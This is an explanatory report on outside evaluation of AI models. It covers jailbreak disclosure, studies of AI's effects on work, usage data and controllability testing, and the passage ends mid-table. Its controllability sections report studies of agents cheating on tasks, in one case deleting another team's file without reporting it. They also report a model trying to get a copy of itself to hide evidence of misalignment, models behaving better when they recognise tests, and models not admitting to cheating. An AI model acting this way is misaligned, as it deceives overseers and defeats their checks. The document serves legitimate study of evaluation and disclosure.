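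Google's bug bounty programme pays up to $30,000 for a flaw in its AI products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, which Google wants users to report through buttons in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack. Google is less restrictive about publication. It wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence" in an older post, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*.

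Researchers outside the private programmes still have some ways to report flaws. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form, open to anyone, for reporting jailbreaks on biological weapons, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these researchers have nowhere safe to report them. When a company accepts more kinds of report, its staff have to sort the serious ones from the rest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute welcomed programmes for safeguard flaws but warned about the extra work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

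### When nobody can recall the copies

A developer can publish a corrected version of a downloadable model, but users have to choose to install it, and an attacker will keep the old one. Other people may have published altered versions that the developer doesn't know about. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that programmes receiving flaw reports must now account for these uncontrolled versions.

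The value of an embargo depends on whom the flaw endangers. Suppose hidden text on a web page can hijack an agent built on a downloadable model. The likely victims are the companies running the agent and their customers. If someone warns the companies privately, they can filter web pages or limit what the agent may do before attackers learn of the flaw.

Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes a downloadable model give instructions for a weapon. The attacker may be the person running a private copy, who has no reason to install a fix. Hosting companies can add filters to their own services, and the developer can train its next model to resist such prompts. Keeping the flaw secret gives them time to do this, but it does little to prevent misuse of private copies, because people can already remove the model's refusals with published methods.

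The best time to warn the developer is before it releases the weights, as was possible with Kimi K3. After release, the evaluator may also need to warn hosting companies, the platform that distributes the files and large businesses that use the model. Each warning makes the flaw harder to keep secret. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the flaw would stay secret 98% of the time with one recipient but only about 55% of the time with 30 (0.98³⁰).

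Dated examples of coordinated disclosure for downloadable models are hard to find. The closest case involves GLM-5.3. On 29 September 2026, 46 days after Z.ai released the weights, Anthropic's researchers publicly reported that they had bypassed the model's safeguards. Outsiders don't have a date for any private report to Z.ai, so they can't tell how much warning the company had, if any.

### A flaw in many developers' models

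Some flaws transfer, meaning that an attack on one developer's model also works on others. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said at a 2024 workshop that it was unclear whom to tell even when a flaw in one API also affected the companies building on it. A flaw that transfers raises the same question for each developer affected. Anthropic, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation, but it is unclear whether the NDAs of the private programmes allow this.

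A group of 34 authors proposed a common system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its three main parts:

- Evaluators would fill in a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For bad outputs, they would also state how often these appear, since a model may fail on only some attempts.
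- Developers would accept safety flaws as well as security flaws, allow anonymous reports and offer a safe harbor to researchers who follow the rules.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone affected, including hosting services, app developers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws it would set the length of the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that without a system for reporting flaws, people either email a developer about a flaw and never hear of it again or broadcast it on social media.

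The first part now exists as working software, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Before building it, the team surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two asked whether the finder had already published or was about to, which a recipient needs to know to judge how urgent a report is. The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and produces a file that other organisations' software can read. It does not accept child sexual abuse material, since merely possessing the evidence can be a crime, and directs finders to the authorities instead.

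The coordination centre is further off. FLARE-AI can list everyone who should receive a report, but when it launched on 1 July 2026 it could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). It also does not negotiate embargoes or decide when they should end. The CERT Coordination Center, which helped develop FLARE-AI, has experience of both and is an obvious candidate for that work. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share information about jailbreaks with each other, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass outsiders' reports to competitors.

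When a flaw affects both API-served and downloadable models, API providers might finish their repairs in days, while some copies of the downloadable models would stay vulnerable for good. A centre that waited until every copy was safe would never publish. It could instead set one publication date for everyone, based on how long the providers, hosts and businesses that can act need to protect their users.

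### Publish promptly or wait?

The case for delaying publication is that attackers can use a published method immediately, while a fix takes time. This case is strongest when the model is served through an API and its provider is already working on the flaw, because waiting a few weeks may prevent nearly all the harm.

One argument for prompt publication is that developers may have a reason not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a risk could later help people sue the developer for negligence. Another argument is that attackers may find the flaw themselves. Research by one of the two authors combined simple techniques that were already public and found tens to hundreds of broad jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Keeping such a flaw secret leaves customers and policymakers uninformed and may not stop attackers from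 exploiting it.

How an embargo should end depends largely on whether developers can fully repair these flaws. Google has argued that content problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, and Anthropic built its new Fable 5 filter in under three weeks. But Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed could therefore last forever, so a calendar deadline is safer.

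The two sides disagree less when they treat disclosing a flaw separately from disclosing how to exploit it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs keep prompts and harmful answers secret but allow researchers to describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Even a general description may prompt attackers to look for the flaw, so it is worth waiting while a provider works on a repair. Researchers have much less reason to wait if the provider never replies to their report.

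## What can outsiders publish about a model's effects on people and work?

Researchers studying a model's effects need evidence about the people who use it. If the model is served through an API, its provider has much of this evidence, including who sent requests, when, and often what they asked. The provider may not be free to share these records, because conversations are private and contracts such as Anthropic's commercial terms make business customers' prompts and outputs confidential. Nobody has complete records for a downloadable model, because a hosting company can log only the requests it handles, and people running private copies don't have to send records to anyone.

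Even complete usage records would leave out much of what researchers want to know. They might show that a programmer asked for code, but not whether the programmer used it, how long the work would have taken without AI, or whether a colleague later had to fix it. Outsiders can study these questions without the provider's records, and they can usually publish their findings without its permission. Their main difficulty is finding participants and tasks that represent ordinary use.

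### Trials of AI at work

A randomised trial assigns AI use to people or tasks by chance, so other differences should roughly even out. METR ran such a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (summarised in METR, 2026). On average, the developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to the effect of current tools.

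METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced task times by 18% for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so neither result ruled out a slowdown.

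METR considers these results unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%, but if the developer withholds those 30 tasks, the trial will find a saving of only 5%.

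It was also hard to measure how long each task took, because some developers worked on another task while an AI agent was running. METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems because everyone had AI and nobody could choose an easier task. The task was to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares two models, it doesn't estimate how much AI helps compared with having none. It also covers only one task, with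 an easily measured result.

Outsiders can also study events they did not arrange. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, many developers had to return to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8, for about two and a half weeks. Yining Hua of Harvard used the suspension as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about Hua's paper, the change had little effect on how often projects accepted, or "merged", developers' work. Starting to use any coding agent made much more difference than switching between models.

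The two findings could both be true. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, and the number of changes a project merges depends on how quickly people review them as well as how quickly developers write them. Hua's evidence is closer to ordinary work, but developers' habits and workloads could also have changed during those weeks for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Asking people how much AI helps

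Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover many kinds of work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

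AI can speed up people's tasks by more than it increases the value of their work, because it also changes which tasks they choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may add little to the research, since the researcher would not have bothered to build it without AI.

Survey respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when METR's first trial found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value, so the results do not directly conflict, but the trial is a good reason to doubt people's own estimates. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find public examples of the work for only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

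The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers about the people they work with, because their answers may be less biased.

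A developer can reach people whom outsiders would struggle to recruit, especially its own staff. METR notes that the reports for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the Mythos report included a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys overestimated their gains because they were thinking about speed.

### Conversations, forums and downloads

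Users can give researchers the conversations that a provider will not release. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT and collected about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them. Other researchers can reread these conversations and dispute how someone has classified them, which they cannot do with a provider's private records. But people who accept such an offer may differ from paying customers, and may avoid sensitive subjects because they know others will read what they write.

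Public forums are one of the few sources of evidence about models that people run privately. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group the posts by topic, and then closely read a sample of discussions about openness, people's reasons for using these models, and how members solve technical problems.

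One member said unannounced API changes had broken their workflows. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. But another member estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Members also complained that local models were hard to install and often worse than closed ones, particularly in languages other than English.

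Many members wanted models without a provider's content restrictions, for uses that included horror stories and erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues found that members generally thought the risk of misuse was low. This is useful evidence of what these users believe, but it doesn't measure misuse, and people who use a model to commit crimes have good reason not to say so on a public forum.

The study can show that a use exists but not how common it is, because people who post on a specialist forum are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than most users. One researcher coded all the data, although the team discussed disagreements. The data end in the month that DeepSeek released R1, so they miss the much more capable downloadable models that followed.

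Download counts cover more people but provide much less information about each one. A rising count is weak evidence that people are using a model, and it doesn't show whether the model benefits them. A company might download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while an automated test that downloads the same files every night adds 365 downloads a year. People may also copy the files from somewhere else, or download them and never run them.

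Incident reports can reveal harms that a survey or trial would miss. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a collection of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions or acted deceptively. The incidents come from developers' public reports, private reports from companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. Such a collection can show that a problem is real but not how often it occurs, because nobody has counted the uses in which nothing went wrong and companies choose which incidents to report.

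### What developers publish about use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published studies based on far more conversations than outsiders could collect. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, matches Claude conversations to a US government list of work tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2025), by OpenAI and outside economists, used automated classifiers to sort messages from consumer accounts without anyone reading them. It found that more than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. The study excluded business accounts, so that figure does not apply to all use of OpenAI's models.

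Outsiders can examine the published totals and methods, but they cannot draw a new sample or check how the classifier labelled particular messages. Small errors can matter a great deal for rare uses. Suppose 2% of conversations ask for medical advice, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them but also mislabels 2% of all other conversations as medical. The reported share would be:

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 3.8%

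A classifier that is right about 98% of the time can still report nearly double the true share of conversations of a given kind. If a developer publishes the classifier's instructions and error rates, outsiders can estimate this kind of mistake and test the same instructions on donated conversations.

A developer can also give an outside evaluator access to internal records. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, in its November assessment of research at Anthropic, tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders could hardly have attempted that estimate from public information, but redactions prevent them from checking it properly.

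Most developers publish little about what happens after release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly assessment led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, use and impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average score across all subjects was 40, down from 58 the year before, partly because the questions and the companies assessed had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

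### Testing a claimed benefit against public records

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it said its models had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It also reports flaws in open-source projects to their maintainers. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger that lists each finding it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can use these records to examine how much the work has helped.

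The security firm VulnCheck has published several times on a model's effects on people and work. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November and listed 7,349 of them in a ledger, but had marked only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the other 7,132 entries. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to maintainers, had yet to report 193, had marked 1,654 as duplicates and had withdrawn 419.

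Because the records are public, other people could check VulnCheck's interpretation as well as its arithmetic. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the review with the dashboard and noticed that Anthropic counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. VulnCheck had used the lower number from the ledger. It had also compared fixes with all 37,966 findings, although most were candidates that no outside firm had reviewed, and maintainers could not respond to findings that Anthropic had not yet reported to them.

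| Fixes counted | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 with a released fix, according to the dashboard | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The last column better measures how often a report leads to a fix, although maintainers may not have had time to deal with the newest reports. The trend also depends on which records are used. Between September and November, the number of fixes VulnCheck found in the ledger rose by only 15, while the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

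VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Anthropic reports on its dashboard that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside security firms were real. That figure covers only 6,376 findings, and it includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without this review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

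Anthropic cannot quietly revise its original ratings to improve that comparison. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the document behind each hash includes the severity ratings at the time, so anyone can check them once Anthropic releases it. Outsiders cannot use the hashes to check findings that are not in the ledger.

The public records also leave out some of the benefit. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own products without telling anyone. VulnCheck notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws it credits to Anthropic, but this is ambiguous evidence because finding flaws early is meant to prevent attacks. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project, so both have an interest in the subject, but that matters much less when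 readers can repeat the calculations themselves.

### Privacy and the need for data

A private conversation may never become safe to publish, unlike a software flaw, which eventually does. Removing names is often not enough, because a message that mentions a rare illness, a job and a small town could identify its writer. Conversations can also contain information about people who never agreed to use the model, such as a user's patients or relatives.

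Researchers can find out how many people use a model for medical questions without seeing the conversations. They need totals, a clear definition of a medical question, and the error rates of the classifier that labels the conversations. A provider could publish these and leave out groups so small that someone could be identified. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold broad usage figures, although a company might have commercial reasons to do so. To judge whether the medical advice was good, someone has to read the answers, and some users' later experiences would matter too.

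For a study of users' conversations, a provider could ask users for consent and let approved researchers read the conversations on a secure system. It could also run the researchers' analysis on its own computers and return only the totals. Either arrangement would let the provider try to block unwelcome results, so the agreement should limit the provider's review to protecting privacy and set a deadline for it. Some laws can require companies to give researchers data, but researchers would still have to protect the people described in it.

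None of these arrangements would work for models that people run on their own machines. A developer could add software that reports how people use its model, but users who control the files could remove it, and many members of r/LocalLLaMA chose local models to keep their data private. Researchers will have to rely on volunteers and accept that they cannot measure total use. They could still learn a good deal by recruiting from workplaces and clinics as well as enthusiasts' forums, and by asking the same people again as the models change.

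## What can outsiders publish about whether a model can be controlled?

A controllability evaluation can support three different claims: that a model follows instructions, that it keeps to its limits even when it would gain by breaking them, and that its safeguards hold against people who try to misuse it. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For instance, a very obedient model may be easy to misuse because it also obeys criminals. Testing each claim properly also requires different access to the model.

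| Claim | What a sound test needs | What outsiders can do without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions | Clear instructions, a fixed model version and a record of what the model did | Almost everything, through a public API |
| It keeps to limits when breaking them would pay | A tempting shortcut, a record of every action, and the raw chain of thought and activations to check whether the model recognised the test | Observe a closed model's actions, but not its hidden reasoning or activations |
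| Its safeguards hold against misuse | Permission to attack the safeguards, and a way to test each one separately | Attack a private copy of a downloadable model, but a closed model only as far as the usage policy allows |

Even showing that a model disobeyed an instruction can be hard. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was told that it was taking a test of its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final answer. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the prompt, asking the model to rely on its own thinking, and Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the problem was gone, but the original result may have been due more to a vague instruction than to disobedience.

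Clearer instructions do not always stop models from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking challenges under three different prompts, and auditors read all 1,518 transcripts. Explicit rules and warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed challenges by cheating under the strictest prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, notes that agents sometimes break such instructions even while citing them in their reasoning.

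### Results from behaviour alone

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a better score. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

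GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test cannot reliably rank the models that cheated least, but it easily separates them from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the others. That would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled that scenario. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so readers can partly check for this. They can also reuse the chart data under an open licence.

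Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Readers therefore can't check whether the instructions were clear, and Hoang's experiment suggests that their clarity can change a result completely. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) built detectable shortcuts into a set of coding tasks so that software can identify cheating automatically. They released every environment and transcript, so outsiders can check their work in full, but developers can also train on it.

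Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to harder work. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on versions that were harder to solve honestly. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that UK AISI ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs. Reading the transcripts is more reliable than asking a model whether it cheated. When UK AISI asked models about their behaviour, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

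The tracker also estimates that a single jailbreak attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% of the time for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 at the 2.9% rate would have a 77% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.971⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but according to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

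### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most cheating tests study one agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered each one, fixing its design, sample size and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

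When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better than rejection, but mainly if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

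Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents 2% of the time. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

The results also depend on the model. About 80% of the agents ran gpt-5.6-luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The study is strong evidence that a model can behave well alone and badly in a team, but these limits make it weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

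Vaid reached the commercial models through their developers' APIs and ran two small downloadable models on a single graphics processor. Vaid could look for an explanation in the activations of one of the downloadable models, Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier scored the model's internal state from 0, for working alone, to 1, for having explicit permission to cheat. The score was 0.49 after the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 after it saw the same cheat without labels, but the confidence intervals overlap. Vaid could not repeat the measurement on gpt-5.6-luna because its weights are secret.

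The paper describes the methods and results in detail, but Vaid plans to release the protocols, individual results and code only with the published article. Until then, other researchers can run similar experiments but cannot fully check those in the paper. They would also have to consider whether OpenAI would treat such a study as "unsolicited safety testing", which its usage policy bans but does not define.

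### What deeper access showed about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. A customer with an ordinary API account might have caught some of the cheating, because it appeared in the model's actions. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, and observed that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

OpenAI also gave METR information that no outside customer could have found. In some incidents during OpenAI's own use, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI also reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions.

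These incidents somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had detected and reported fairly overt misbehaviour, which suggested that it would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR gave OpenAI credit for monitoring its internal use closely and for not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

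This reasoning is incomplete because the incidents show that OpenAI's monitoring catches some misbehaviour, but not how much it misses. The monitoring is likely to catch the clumsiest attempts first. OpenAI could measure what share it misses by planting known examples of misbehaviour in its records and counting how many its monitors find. METR itself says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are getting better at evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

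METR described the incidents in a few general phrases, so readers can't tell how many there were or how serious each was. METR was writing under a contract that let OpenAI block conclusions that relied on private information.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it weakens any published reassurance about the model. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats 8% of the time when it thinks the work is real. It would cheat in 0.1 × 8% = 0.8% of tests. An evaluator who saw only its actions could not distinguish it from a model that cheats 0.8% of the time everywhere.

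Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives experimental evidence that OpenAI's o3 model misbehaves less when its reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo worked with OpenAI to edit that reasoning. When they removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so an evaluator who relied on the unedited model would have seen only about half the misbehaviour that occurred without those passages. When they inserted such passages in another experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

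A model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought, so reading the chain of thought does not solve the problem. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found explicit signs of test awareness 0.8% of the time and signs in the model's internal activity 6.5% of the time.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. Declining was probably more useful to readers than publishing a good score with a caveat.

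Test awareness does not always make models look safer. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that it takes several forms with different effects on behaviour. A model may be more likely to comply with a request if it identifies the test as one of ability rather than safety. The paper recommends that evaluators report which kinds of awareness they saw, not just a total.

Outsiders don't need anyone's permission to study whether a downloadable model can be controlled. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that altering the internal signal that separates tests from real use in Llama-3.1-8B affected the model's behaviour on three tasks, while random changes of the same size did not. Results from such a small model may not apply to the largest closed ones.

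Reports from ordinary users avoid this problem because the model really is in use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, including 622 about destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them into categories. The reports are a good source of ideas for tests, but like other incident reports, they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave.

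### The case for white-box access

Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume that test awareness is always present and that it affects every black-box result. It therefore wants them to have, at a minimum:

- the raw chain of thought;
- the ability to fine-tune the model;
- versions with reduced safeguards;
- the model's activations, which Apollo thinks training is less likely to disguise than its words.

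Some developers can also reduce test awareness by suppressing the internal signals associated with it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. More generally, it proposes giving them whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This is the most practical of Apollo's proposals because system cards often describe the developer's methods, so outsiders could see when they had been denied the same access.

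Apollo would benefit from the change because it carries out evaluations of this kind, but much of its evidence comes from developers' own system cards. White-box evidence also needs interpretation, since a signal that appears to mean "this is a test" might partly reflect the prompt's format. Access alone would not provide the settled measurement methods that Cotra finds missing.

Developers worry about leaks and misuse. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters will learn where those filters are weak, and that information would help an attacker if it leaked. An evaluator could also infer a model's size and design from its output probabilities. A malicious one could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

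Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. A developer can also offer some white-box tools through a special API without handing over the weights. Apollo suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to later research.

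*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September 2026. Under these principles, assessors would get grey-box access to test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks and whether they stop people from getting dangerous help in biology and cybersecurity. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

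Deeper access therefore gives stronger evidence, but fewer people can check it. When Vaid reports that an agent cheated, anyone with an API account can try a similar experiment. But readers have to trust an evaluator who reports finding no sign of deception in a closed model's activations, unless the developer gives a second team the same access.

### Models that others have retrained

Anyone can retrain a downloadable model, so a controllability result applies only to the version the evaluator tested. Retraining can greatly weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared general models with versions that other people had fine-tuned for medicine. On its measure of unsafe answers to risky medical questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.6 and a derivative called UltraMedical scored 61.2. Another medical derivative scored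 only 4.8.

It may not even affect safety in the same direction each time. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested medical models as controllers for care robots and found consistent safety improvements in UltraMedical, while three other medical families became less safe. The two studies gave the models different jobs and may have used different sizes of UltraMedical. An evaluator who had read only one of them could easily have published the wrong general conclusion.

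Measuring the safety of fine-tuned models adds further uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprising variation in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers, which automated judges could not score reliably. The choice of benchmark or judge could change the conclusion.

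Models have far too many derivatives for evaluators to test them all. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small models, and chose 14 models from two of those families for its main evaluation. Many people also remove models' safeguards on purpose. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models altered in this way on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, which people had repackaged an average of 2.4 times each.

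An evaluator can show exactly which weights a result applies to by publishing their hash. Anyone who downloads a copy can then check whether it matches. If the hashes differ, even if only because the copy was compressed, the published score may not apply. A company that plans to use a modified version should test that version, with the instructions and tools it will have when deployed.

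## What do governments require, publish and withhold?

A government can require developers to give outside evaluators access, require someone to publish the results, and protect evaluators who speak about their findings. A law may include one of these measures without the others. Laws in the European Union and three US states now cover some of them.

| Law or policy | Must the developer admit outside evaluators? | Must anyone publish the results? | May evaluators speak freely? |
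|---|---|---|---|
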